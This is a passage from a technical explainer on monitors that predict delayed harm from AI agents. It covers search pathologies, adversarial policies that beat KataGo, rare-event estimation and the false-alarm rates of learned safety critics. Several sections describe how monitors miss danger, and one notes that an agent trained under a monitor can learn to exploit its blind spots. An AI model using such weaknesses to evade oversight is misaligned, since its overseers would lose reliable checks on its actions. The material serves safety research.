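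UCT can still fail on one-player problems. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a chain of *D* steps, at each of which the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/*D*, and stopping at each later step gives 1/*D* less than at the one before. Continuing to the end earns a reward of 1. Because the rewards fall at every step before the end, UCT keeps returning to the early exits. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends it to AlphaGo's formula. With 25 steps, one variant of UCT needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ simulated runs to reach the end for the first time, while a plain search through all branches needs 2²⁵ steps, or about 34 million. With 20 steps, AlphaGo's formula needs at least 2²⁰⁴⁸ runs if the network assigns both actions equal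 probability.

A delayed harm can have the same structure for a monitor that searches for danger, if each step on a route looks slightly safer than the last until the final one causes a disaster. But the proof assumes that the search keeps revisiting branches it has already finished. Orseau and Munos note that the bound would not apply to a search that never visits the same final state twice, which is easy to arrange in a deterministic environment.

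### When more search makes decisions worse

In the chain, UCT is slow but would eventually find the right answer. Lookahead pathology is a different problem, in which a program makes worse decisions when it searches more. Researchers discovered it in the 1980s in artificial board games, using exhaustive search. Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that it can also affect UCT.

In their games, every position is a win for one of two players. The winning player always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, only one move is correct whenever the winning player has to choose. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT with a budget of *N* iterations behaves pathologically in these games if the critical rate is 1 and the exploration constant satisfies

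*c ≥ √( N³ / (2 ln N) )*

This holds even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. For 1,000 iterations, the condition on *c* requires a value of about 8,500, far above the 0.4 that Ramanujan and colleagues used in chess. Such a large constant makes the search spread its visits evenly over all branches. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is almost the same after a good first move as after a bad one, because both players keep making random mistakes, so the averages become harder to tell apart as the search goes deeper.

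Nguyen and Ramanujan found pathology in experiments well beyond the theorem's conditions. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluation method they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many possible moves and the search spread its visits evenly. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. They estimated a critical rate above 0.9 for about 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, but they did not test whether more search makes UCT worse at chess.

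The theorem covers only two-player games, and its proof does not carry over directly to a monitor that checks whether a single agent can still avoid harm. In two-player games, the opponent's mistakes can turn a lost position back into a winning one. A single agent past the point of no return cannot recover this way, so every future after a fatal action ends in harm. With perfect labels, the search would find some safe futures after the right action and none after the fatal one, at any depth.

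But the difference can become too small to detect. If one action in four is safe at each step, 1 in 64 futures is safe after three steps and 1 in 4,096 after six. At a depth of six, a classifier that mislabels 1% of states would produce about 40 false safe labels for every real safe future. Nguyen and Ramanujan also mention earlier studies that found pathology in single-agent problems, including path-finding.

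Exact labels can prevent deeper search from making decisions worse. In the 1980s, Abramson studied a game in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* in which two players take turns cutting up a board of ones and zeros until one square is left. In several versions of the game, a program that judged boards by counting the ones played worse with deeper search. After Abramson added a rule that recognised certain patterns, such as a full row of ones, as forced wins, deeper search no longer made play worse in any of those versions. A monitor can similarly label states past the point of no return as unsafe. If the belt robot's monitor recognises any position between the rails as lost, it does not have to search as far as the fall.

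Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against the search budget before using UCT in a new application. For a monitor, this would mean replaying situations whose outcomes are known, using several search budgets, and counting the missed dangers and false alarms at each.

### What happened when KataGo searched more

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested search against an opponent that looks for blind spots. They trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. KataGo combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Each pass down the search tree is called a visit. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

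| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo had a patch against an earlier, simpler trick in the first two rows but not in the last two. Without the patch, the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, so the patch does not explain the difference. The last two rows are based on so few games that chance could explain the gap between them.

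The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists games with positions in which KataGo failed to find the correct move even with a billion visits.

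More search helped so little because the same network evaluated every position in the tree. Averaging reduces errors only if they differ from one position to the next. If each estimate is off by about 0.2 in a random direction, the average of 1,000 estimates is typically off by less than 0.01, but if the network overrates every position with a ring by 0.2, the average stays off by 0.2 however many visits the search makes. A comment under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggests that the network may have learned a shortcut for counting the empty points around a group of stones, which the group needs to avoid capture. The shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and training would rarely include the rings for which it fails.

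A lookahead monitor with a learned safety critic has the same weakness. Suppose the critic's training data included no robots between the rails, and it rates every position there as safe. If the rollouts stop before the fall, 512 and 512,000 rollouts will give the same wrong answer. Extending the rollouts by a few moves to include the fall would correct the answer, because the monitor could then use the actual outcome instead of the critic's rating.

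An agent that trains while a monitor is active can also find the monitor's blind spots without intending to. If a harmful action earns reward and the monitor allows it, training will make the agent take it more often.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began training the program on positions with rings in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, with no wins in 50 games against a network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, who writes on a Go forum as lightvector, said in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that most of the improvement was in positions shortly before the capture. A player could still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier, so the training helped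 least when the delay was longest.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. The first defence was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. One adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another used a new attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games against an older network at 512 visits.

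For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo for nine rounds, each against an adversary that had learned to beat the previous version. The final version still lost 42% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary that had used about a quarter as much computation. More search did help against a different adversary, whose win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

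The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, but it lost to the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from the training method, in which a program plays only against itself. This suggests that adding a second network of a different design to a monitor may not help much if both networks learn from the same kind of experience.

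*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, August 2026) reports that Ke Jie, a winner of eight major Go titles, said on a livestream that people could now beat the strongest programs by playing in a deliberately confusing and foolish way. His remark is not a test of that claim.

### Ways to spend less

A monitor can save computation by running a quick check on every action and searching only when the check flags one. If the check takes *s* steps, the search takes *S* steps and the check flags a fraction *f* of actions, the monitor averages *s + f × S* steps per action. On the belt, searching the complete tree for six moves takes 5,460 steps. A four-step check that flags 1% of actions would reduce the average to about 59 steps.

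The check also limits what the monitor can detect. If it raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous actions and the search confirms 95% of those, the monitor catches 76%. A check that uses little computation is most likely to miss delayed unsafe actions. On the belt, a check of only the next state would raise no alarm until move 6. Giacobbe and Kroening's Atari shield avoids this problem by using the agent's own simulated plan as the check, since that plan extends as far ahead as the full search.

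Soemers and colleagues use a one-step check differently, for games that allow only 40 milliseconds per decision. Before the tree search starts, the program tries each action several times and discards any that lose immediately more often than the safest one. This prevents obvious blunders when there is time for only a few simulations. The check can miss risky actions because it relies on a small sample. For example, an action with a 10% chance of immediate loss would show no losses in 10 tries about 35% of the time.

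The monitor can also deepen its search gradually, looking one step ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. Repeating the shallow searches adds little computation because the deepest search takes most of the steps. On the belt, searching to every depth from one to six takes 7,272 steps, a third more than going straight to six. The monitor then always has a verdict ready, but the verdict covers only the depth it reached and can miss a harm one step later.

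Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels. They sample each action *C* times at the root and *γ²ⁱC* times at depth *i*, where *γ* is the discount factor. This reduces the running time to about the square root of the original. Discounting justifies the reduction because it makes distant rewards count for less. A monitor that gives a distant disaster its full weight has a discount factor of 1, so the formula would not reduce the number of samples at any depth. If the monitor still took fewer samples at deeper levels, it would be least thorough at the distance where delayed harm occurs.

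A monitor that estimates policy risk can instead skip branches that the agent is unlikely to enter. It can then add their total probability to its risk estimate, as if they all ended in harm. If it finds a risk of 5% and has skipped branches with a total probability of 2%, the true risk is at most 7%. This limit holds only if the monitor's estimates are exact for the branches it searched and the agent's policy has not changed.

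After the agent acts, the monitor can also reuse the part of its previous search tree below the chosen action. With full enumeration, the saving is modest. On the belt, the reused part covers the first five of the next six moves, but the sixth layer requires most of the computation, so the monitor saves only 25% of the steps. A selective search can save more if most of its visits already went to the action the agent chose.

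Old results can mislead when chance is involved, because some come from outcomes that did not happen. Soemers and colleagues therefore multiply the old scores and visit counts by a factor between 0 and 1 before searching again. At 0 the program keeps only the shape of the tree, and at 1 it keeps the old results in full. A high factor would make a monitor slow to react to new danger, since a long record of safe visits would hold down its average estimate of danger.

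Merging identical states can reduce computation the most, as in the belt example, but only if the states really are identical. In the water-tank example, two states can have the same water level, but the valve may be free to close in one and have to stay open for two more seconds in the other. A monitor that merged them could approve an action that is safe in only one.

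## Why is the risk of a delayed outcome hard to estimate?

A competent agent rarely causes harm, so all of a monitor's rollouts can end safely even though the risk is real. Suppose an action leads to harm with probability 0.001. The chance that 512 rollouts contain no harm is 0.999⁵¹², or about 60%, and the monitor then estimates the risk as zero. The smallest nonzero estimate is 1/512, nearly twice the true value, and it occurs when exactly one rollout ends in harm, which happens about 31% of the time.

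### How many rollouts a rare harm requires

Relative error is the typical error of an estimate as a fraction of the true probability. For a harm of probability μ and *N* independent rollouts, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give it as

*√( (1 − μ) / (μN) )*

The number of rollouts needed for a given relative error is therefore roughly proportional to 1/μ.

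| Probability of harm | Chance that 512 rollouts contain no harm | Rollouts for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | 900 |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 60% | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 999,900 |
| 0.000000001 | Almost 100% | 100 billion |

A bound on absolute error does not solve this problem. The rollout bound for approximate model-based shielding ensures that the estimate is probably within 0.09 of the true risk, which is enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 30% one. But if the true risk is 0.001, estimates of zero and 0.09 are both within the bound, even though the second is 90 times too high. At that risk, a monitor that ran no rollouts and always reported zero would also satisfy the bound. By the same formula, reducing the permitted error to 0.0001, a tenth of the risk, would take about 265 million rollouts. About 660,000 would be enough for a risk this small,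 but the formula gives a higher number because it also has to cover risks near 50%, where random samples vary most.

If the true risk were above 0.6%, there would be less than a 5% chance that all 512 rollouts were safe. A result of 512 safe rollouts is therefore enough evidence for a monitor that enforces a 10% limit on a single decision, but not for one that has to keep the risk below 0.1%.

Developers who test an agent before release face the same difficulty. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε trials. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, a manufacturer has to test a car for at least 100 million miles to show that it is worth releasing. The researchers also compared 50 versions of an agent that keeps a simulated human body standing. After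 500,000 random test episodes, more than training had used, 36 had never fallen, so developers could not use the tests to choose among those 36.

### Simulating failures more often than they occur

Importance sampling reduces the number of rollouts by drawing them from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which harm is common. Each harmful rollout then counts for less, to correct for this. If *p(τ)* is the real probability of a trajectory τ and *q(τ)* is its probability under the proposal, the estimated risk is

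*(1/N) Σ w(τᵢ) · h(τᵢ), where w(τ) = p(τ) / q(τ)*

Here *h* is 1 if the rollout ends in harm and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the rollout's weight.

Suppose the robot beside the conveyor belt steps on with probability 0.01 and, once it reaches the gap, stays on with probability 0.01. It falls only if it does both, so the risk is 0.0001. The proposal raises both probabilities to 0.5.

| Trajectory | Real probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Harm? |
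|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steps on | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | No |
| Steps on, gets off at the gap | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0396 | No |
| Steps on, stays on | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | Yes |

A quarter of the rollouts now end in a fall, and each of these counts as 0.0004 of a fall. The average is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, which is the true risk. With 1,000 rollouts the relative error is about 5.5%, while ordinary sampling would need about 3.3 million rollouts for the same accuracy.

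The monitor must be able to run a simulator of the environment, but it does not need to inspect the simulator or have a formula for the environment. Corso and colleagues show that the environment's transition probabilities appear in both *p* and *q* and cancel, which leaves only the probabilities of the choices that the proposal changed.

The proposal does have to cover every route to harm. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the squared relative error as

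*(1/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]*

where *r* is the share of the proposal's rollouts that end in harm, and *D* measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of the different harmful trajectories. In the belt example, *r* is 0.25 and *D* is 0, because there is only one way to fall.

Suppose there is a second way to fall, also with a real probability of 0.0001, and the proposal produces it only once in a million rollouts. The true risk is now 0.0002, and *D* is about 62,500. A batch of 1,000 rollouts will almost always miss the second way to fall and give an estimate of about 0.0001, half the true risk. Such a batch shows no sign of the error, because every fall in it has the same weight. In about one batch in 1,000, a single rollout falls the second way, with a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 0.1. The estimates are correct on average because these rare, very large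 overestimates balance the many underestimates.

### Why the weights explode over long horizons

A trajectory's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so small differences between the real distribution and the proposal compound. Suppose a robot turns left or right with equal probability at every step, and the proposal makes it turn left 60% of the time. If the turns don't affect the harm, changing their probabilities only adds noise. After 100 steps, the weights can range from about 0.00000001 to about 5 billion. The table shows how many ordinary rollouts 1,000 of these weighted rollouts are equivalent to.

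| Steps | Equivalent number of ordinary rollouts |
|---|---|
| 20 | 442 |
| 100 | 17 |
| 200 | 0.3 |

Delayed harm makes this worse because many uneventful steps may separate the dangerous choice from its outcome. The proposal should change only the few steps that matter, so that the ratio is exactly 1 at all the others. It therefore has to depend on the state, so that it pushes the belt robot towards a mistake only at the gap.

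### Four ways to build a proposal

Uesato and colleagues avoided long products by changing only how episodes start. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of a race track or the initial pose of a simulated body. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide training data (the simulated body fell about once in 110,000 episodes), so they trained the network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agents, which failed more often. To estimate risk, their program draws a start at random and accepts it with probability √*f*, where *f* is the predicted chance of failure. It then weights each failure in proportion to 1/√*f*. The table gives the results for a typical agent.

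| Episodes needed | Driving, random tests | Driving, with predictor | Simulated body, random tests | Simulated body, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the risk to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor found failures 198 times faster in driving and 3,100 times faster with the simulated body, but it reduced the work of estimating the risk by factors of only 14 and 34. Estimation improved less because it has to account for all failures, while a search can stop at the first. The method also relies on the finished agent failing in the same kinds of situation as the weaker versions did. It cannot make unlucky events more common after the episode has started, and delayed harm often results from such events.

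Corso and colleagues changed the random events at every step instead. They tested a controller that has to keep a pendulum upright for 20 steps while random forces push it. The controller fails about twice in 100,000 runs. A neural network learned to choose the pushes according to the pendulum's current state. Because early versions of the network caused few real failures, the program at first counted the worst runs in each batch as failures and gradually tightened the standard.

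Ordinary sampling produces about one failure in 50,000 runs on average, so its estimate from that many runs was typically off by about 100%. When the pushes could take any strength, the estimate from a single learned proposal was off by 51%, almost always too low, because the proposal usually learned to topple the pendulum in only one direction. Using two proposals, one for each direction, reduced the error to 10%. In early experiments, the method failed on problems that required choosing many separate quantities at each step.

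Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, designed a method called SPAIS for longer and more complicated runs. It repeats these steps:

1. A network suggests a distribution of disturbances for each state, and the program uses it to simulate a batch of trajectories.
2. The program scores each trajectory with a smoothed version of the failure rule, so that a near miss counts for more than a run that was never in danger.
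3. It compares each new trajectory with one it has stored and replaces the stored one with a probability that depends on their weights. The stored set gradually comes to resemble the real distribution of failures.
4. It trains the network to make the stored trajectories more likely.

The table shows the average error, as a share of the true failure probability, over 10 trials of 50,000 runs each.

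| System | Steps | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary sampling | 2022 method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 47% | 6% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 91% | 18% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 41% | 9% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 94% | 9% |

On both aircraft systems, the 2022 method underestimated the risk by 91% on average, which made it less accurate than ordinary sampling. SPAIS worked even over 200 steps. For the F-16, it learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up, which delays the manoeuvre.

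SPAIS needs a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. Many delayed harms have no such score. Yang and colleagues give the example of a software agent deleting important data, which either happens or does not. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, estimates the probability of rare events in a language model's output. It uses a yes-or-no rule to define the event and a separate score to guide the search. This score only has to be related to the event. In the data example, it could be the probability the model assigns to a delete command.

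The method trains a copy of the language model to raise this score, with a penalty for departing from the original at each step. The penalty increases when the observed weights become too uneven. The trained copy is then used as the proposal. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events whose probabilities they could measure independently, most of them the appearance of a particular word in a short text. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in texts of 50 tokens, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the 38,400 texts generated to train each proposal, the method used less than 1/900 as much computation as ordinary sampling.

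The method saved less computation for more complicated events. For three given words appearing in any order, which had a probability of about four in a million, it used 11 times less computation than ordinary sampling. For a common sequence of words, with a probability of 0.26%, it used about 59 times more, because training took far more computation than drawing samples. An error of up to a factor of ten is also large for a monitor, since an estimate of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%.

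In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a language model's internal activations instead of retraining it, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Their method requires examples of harmful output to find the right adjustment.

Estimates can also be too high. One approach transforms a model's activations to remove the correlations between them, though the transformed activations can still depend on one another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that distortion in this approach leads mainly to overestimates for rare events.

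### Copying promising rollouts

Another family of methods leaves every probability unchanged and only chooses which rollouts get more computation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause a batch of half-written texts at regular intervals and group them by how likely they seem to end in harm. They add copies to groups that seem likely to end in harm but have few members, and remove texts from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If one text with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001 and continues separately.

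This approach doesn't multiply ratios of probabilities, and its estimate is correct on average however the program sorts the texts, but the sorting affects how accurate the estimate is. In a test with an event of probability 0.0000124, the best version was as accurate as ordinary sampling that used about twice as many samples, while sorting at random was more than five times worse than ordinary sampling. Even with one of the better versions, individual estimates typically varied by more than the probability itself. A game emulator could support the same approach, because it can save and copy any state.

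All of these studies estimated a risk before deployment, from a fixed prompt or a fixed distribution of starting conditions, and could use thousands of runs to do so. A monitor needs a new estimate before every action. Its developers would have to train a proposal in advance to work from any state the agent might reach, and retrain it when the agent's policy changes.

### Small risks add up

The tolerated risk applies to one window of time, but an agent may run for far longer. If every 30-step window had a 10% risk of a violation, the chance of getting through 100 windows without one would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The table compares this with lower risks.

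| Risk per window | Chance of no violation in 100 windows | Chance that 512 rollouts contain a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 5% |

To complete 100 windows safely nine times out of ten, an agent needs a risk of about 0.1% per window. At that risk, most batches of 512 rollouts contain no violation, so the monitor's results can't establish whether the agent meets the standard.

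The figure of 0.00003 is far too low an estimate of a monitored agent's chance of completing 100 windows safely. The calculation applies the full 10% risk to every window, although most situations carry much less. It also allows for no intervention for 30 steps, but the monitor checks again at every step and can stop many of the mistakes counted in its first estimate. If later checks would prevent 9.5 of the 10 percentage points, the remaining risk is 0.5% per window and the chance of completing all 100 safely rises to 61%.

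Checking again does not reduce the risk of a gamble whose result is immediate.

Multiplying the windows' probabilities of safety also assumes that the windows are independent. Suppose one trip in ten takes place on ice, where every window has a 10% risk, and the other trips have no risk. The average risk per window is 1%, and multiplying would give a 37% chance of a safe trip. The actual chance is about 90%, because almost none of the icy trips end safely and all the others do.

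Sampling a language model repeatedly can expose a small risk of harm. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. When it produced its single most predictable answer to each, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% had led to at least one. Small risks also add up across users. A model that answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful answer a day on average and has a 63% chance of producing at least one each day.

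### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is unsafe. A monitor detects 99% of unsafe actions and raises a false alarm for 1% of safe ones. Out of a million actions, it produces these results:

| Actions | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 warnings, about 1%, are correct. An operator whose agent takes 10,000 actions a day would receive about 100 warnings a day, of which roughly one would be correct, and might soon start to ignore them.

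Better detection hardly helps, because even with perfect detection only about 1% of the warnings would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.1%, about 9% of the warnings are correct, and at 0.01%, about half are. A second check on flagged actions could achieve the same improvement if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. Independent mistakes are unlikely if both checks use the same world model.

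A monitor can be useful even if most of its warnings are wrong. In this example, the shield intervenes unnecessarily about 101 times for every harm it prevents. That may be worthwhile if an intervention makes a robot wait for a second and the harm is a collision, but it isn't if each intervention stops a factory.

Tests can hide this problem. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions, 99% of this monitor's warnings would be correct. The figure falls to 1% in use only because unsafe actions are much rarer. It also falls as the agent improves, even if the monitor stays the same, because there are fewer unsafe actions to detect.

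### What more rollouts cannot correct

Running more rollouts reduces the random error in the monitor's risk estimate, but it does not correct errors caused by the monitor's model, horizon or labels.

The risk is hard to estimate partly because the outcome can depend on hidden state, which the monitor cannot observe. Suppose 1% of cars have worn brakes that the monitor cannot detect, and an action is fatal in those cars and harmless in the rest. A monitor that assumes normal brakes estimates zero risk for every car. A monitor that samples worn brakes in 1% of rollouts estimates a 1% risk, which is correct on average across the fleet but slightly too high for cars with normal brakes and far too low for cars with worn brakes. Delecki and colleagues model part of this uncertainty by letting sensor readings differ from the true state, for example through errors in the measured position of a pedestrian.

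Hidden state causes a different error when the monitor searches for an escape. For example, a robot may face two doors, one of which leads to a pit, and be unable to tell which. If the monitor places the pit at random in each simulation and then searches for a safe route, it finds the safe door every time and estimates the lowest achievable risk as zero. The robot's real risk is 50%, because the search uses the pit's location, which the robot does not have. The monitor can avoid this error by testing a fallback policy that receives only the robot's sensor readings.

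A limited horizon lowers the estimate of policy risk, because a rollout that would end in harm one step past the horizon counts as safe. If harm is equally likely to occur at any point in the next 100 steps, a monitor with a 30-step horizon counts only 30% of the risk. The cut-off can also make the more dangerous of two actions look safer. With the same horizon, an action with a 2% risk of harm within 10 steps looks worse than one with a 20% risk at step 40, so a shield that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk would choose the second.

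Harmful outcomes that nobody has labelled as harmful lower the estimate in the same way. Adding the label later may not correct the estimate if the monitor reuses old rollouts from importance sampling. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening the definition of a toxic story after sampling had finished, which raised the true probability from 0.000044 to 0.00029. Two methods whose proposals targeted the original definition had rarely produced the newly included stories, and underestimated the new probability by 58% and 61%. The method that copies promising texts had drawn every text from the original model, so its estimates were within 3% in all three versions that sorted texts using the model's internal activations.

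When harm is rare, labeling futures as harmful too broadly greatly inflates the risk estimate. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of safe futures as harmful, an action with a true risk of 0.0001 gets an estimate of about 0.01, a hundred times too high. Keeping the relative error to 10% for this action would require a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000.

A monitor's estimate can be too high or too low if it mispredicts how other people will react. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the probability of failure relative to a model of disturbances, which can include the actions of pedestrians and other drivers. Designers build this model from expert knowledge or data. If real pedestrians step into the road three times as often as simulated ones, the monitor's estimate of that risk is a third of the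 true value. If harm requires this to happen twice, the estimate is a ninth of the true value. If the simulated pedestrians are more reckless than real ones, the estimate is too high. People may also change their behaviour once the agent is in use, for example by cutting in front of a car that always brakes, and data from before its release cannot include this. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request to a language model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

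Finally, a shield removes the evidence needed to check it. When it blocks an action, nobody observes what the action would have caused, so correct interventions and false alarms look the same in the records. In the example with a million actions, the records would contain one accident among about 990,000 allowed actions. Someone who used them to estimate the agent's risk without the shield would get about one in a million, which is a hundred times too low, and might conclude that the shield was unnecessary.

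Operators can recover some of the evidence by letting a random sample of flagged actions go ahead where an accident would do little damage, such as on a test track. If they allow 2% of them, each resulting accident represents 50 among all the flagged actions. In the example, about 202 flagged actions would go ahead and about two would cause an accident, which is too few for an accurate estimate. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 accidents, and the shield prevented only 99 over the million actions.

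## Can harm be predicted without simulating the future?

Simulation takes time before every action and requires a simulator or a world model. A monitor can avoid these requirements by learning from experience which situations tend to end in harm, using a safety critic or a classifier trained on past episodes. It could also read the agent's plan, which some agents write out and others appear to represent in their neural network activity.

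### Comparing an episode with past failures

In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a monitor that predicts safety violations from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the return from each available action. The monitor needs no description of the environment and no access to the agent's network. To train it, the researchers ran the finished agent many times from different starting points and labelled each episode safe or unsafe.

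Exact states rarely recur, so the program first sorts them into groups. Two states belong to the same group if they give the same value of

*⌈Q(s, a) / d⌉*

for every action *a*, where the brackets mean rounding up and *d* sets how coarse the groups are. With *d* = 0.2, Q-values of 0.31 and 0.39 both round up to 2, while 0.41 rounds up to 3. In a highway driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

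A list of ones and zeros then records which groups the episode has visited so far. A random forest uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation. The forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the training data. The list omits the order of the visits but includes every group visited since the episode began, so an early choice can still raise the estimate much later.

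At each step the monitor also calculates a confidence interval,

*average prediction ± 1.96 × σ / √m*

where *m* is the number of trees and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. It raises the alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%. If 100 trees each vote "safe" or "unsafe", 41 votes for "unsafe" are enough. The interval reflects only how much the trees disagree, not how much data they learned from. With 1,000 trees it would be narrower, and an alarm would take about 47% of the votes, although the monitor would know nothing more about the agent.

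Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on three standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and must stay within 2.4 units of the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain speed and must not cross the left border. In the highway task, a car must avoid collisions for 30 steps. Between 6% and 13% of the training episodes were unsafe. The table gives the results for 1,000 new episodes of each task.

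| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average warning, in steps | 104.5 | 74.2 | 3.1 |
| Shortest warning, in steps | 67 | 57 | 1 |
| False alarms if the lower end must reach 50% | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Average warning if the lower end must reach 50% | 83.4 | 50.8 | 3.0 |

The long warnings in the first two tasks are less surprising given that the starting position determines the outcome. Nothing random happens in either task after the start, and the agent always takes the same action in the same state, so the monitor only has to recognise which kind of episode is under way. On the highway, where the agent could observe only part of the traffic, the monitor missed a third of the collisions, and roughly half of its alarms were false. Counting how often the episode had visited each group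 made predictions more accurate late in the episode, but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

These agents also failed often. If an agent failed in one in 10,000 episodes, nearly all alarms would be false even at Cart-Pole's false-alarm rate of about 1%. Collecting 200 unsafe episodes for training would also take about two million runs.

The monitor also depends on the agent's reward. In all three tasks, a violation reduced reward, either through a penalty or by ending the episode early, so the agent's Q-values already partly reflected danger. If harm doesn't reduce reward, a dangerous state can have the same Q-values as a safe one, and the monitor will put them in the same group. Another weakness is that the monitor ignores states that fit no known group, so an unfamiliar situation adds nothing to the estimated risk. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent in such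 states, but decided against it because their episodes contained only a few.

### How a safety critic learns about distant harm

A classifier of this kind learns from whole episodes, while a safety critic learns from single steps. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a network to satisfy

*Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]*

Here *I(s)* is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over possible outcomes. In a safe state, the risk of an action is therefore the risk at the next step multiplied by a discount factor γ.

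This equation passes information about a harm backwards. After the robot on the conveyor belt has fallen once, the first update raises the critic's estimate only for move 6. The next update uses that higher estimate to raise the estimate for move 5, and after five rounds the estimate has also risen for the move at the gap in the rail. The steps don't have to come from the same episode. One record may show a robot passing the gap, and another, from a different day, may show a robot falling off the end. Once trained, the critic evaluates an action in a single pass through the network, whether the harm is five steps away or 500.

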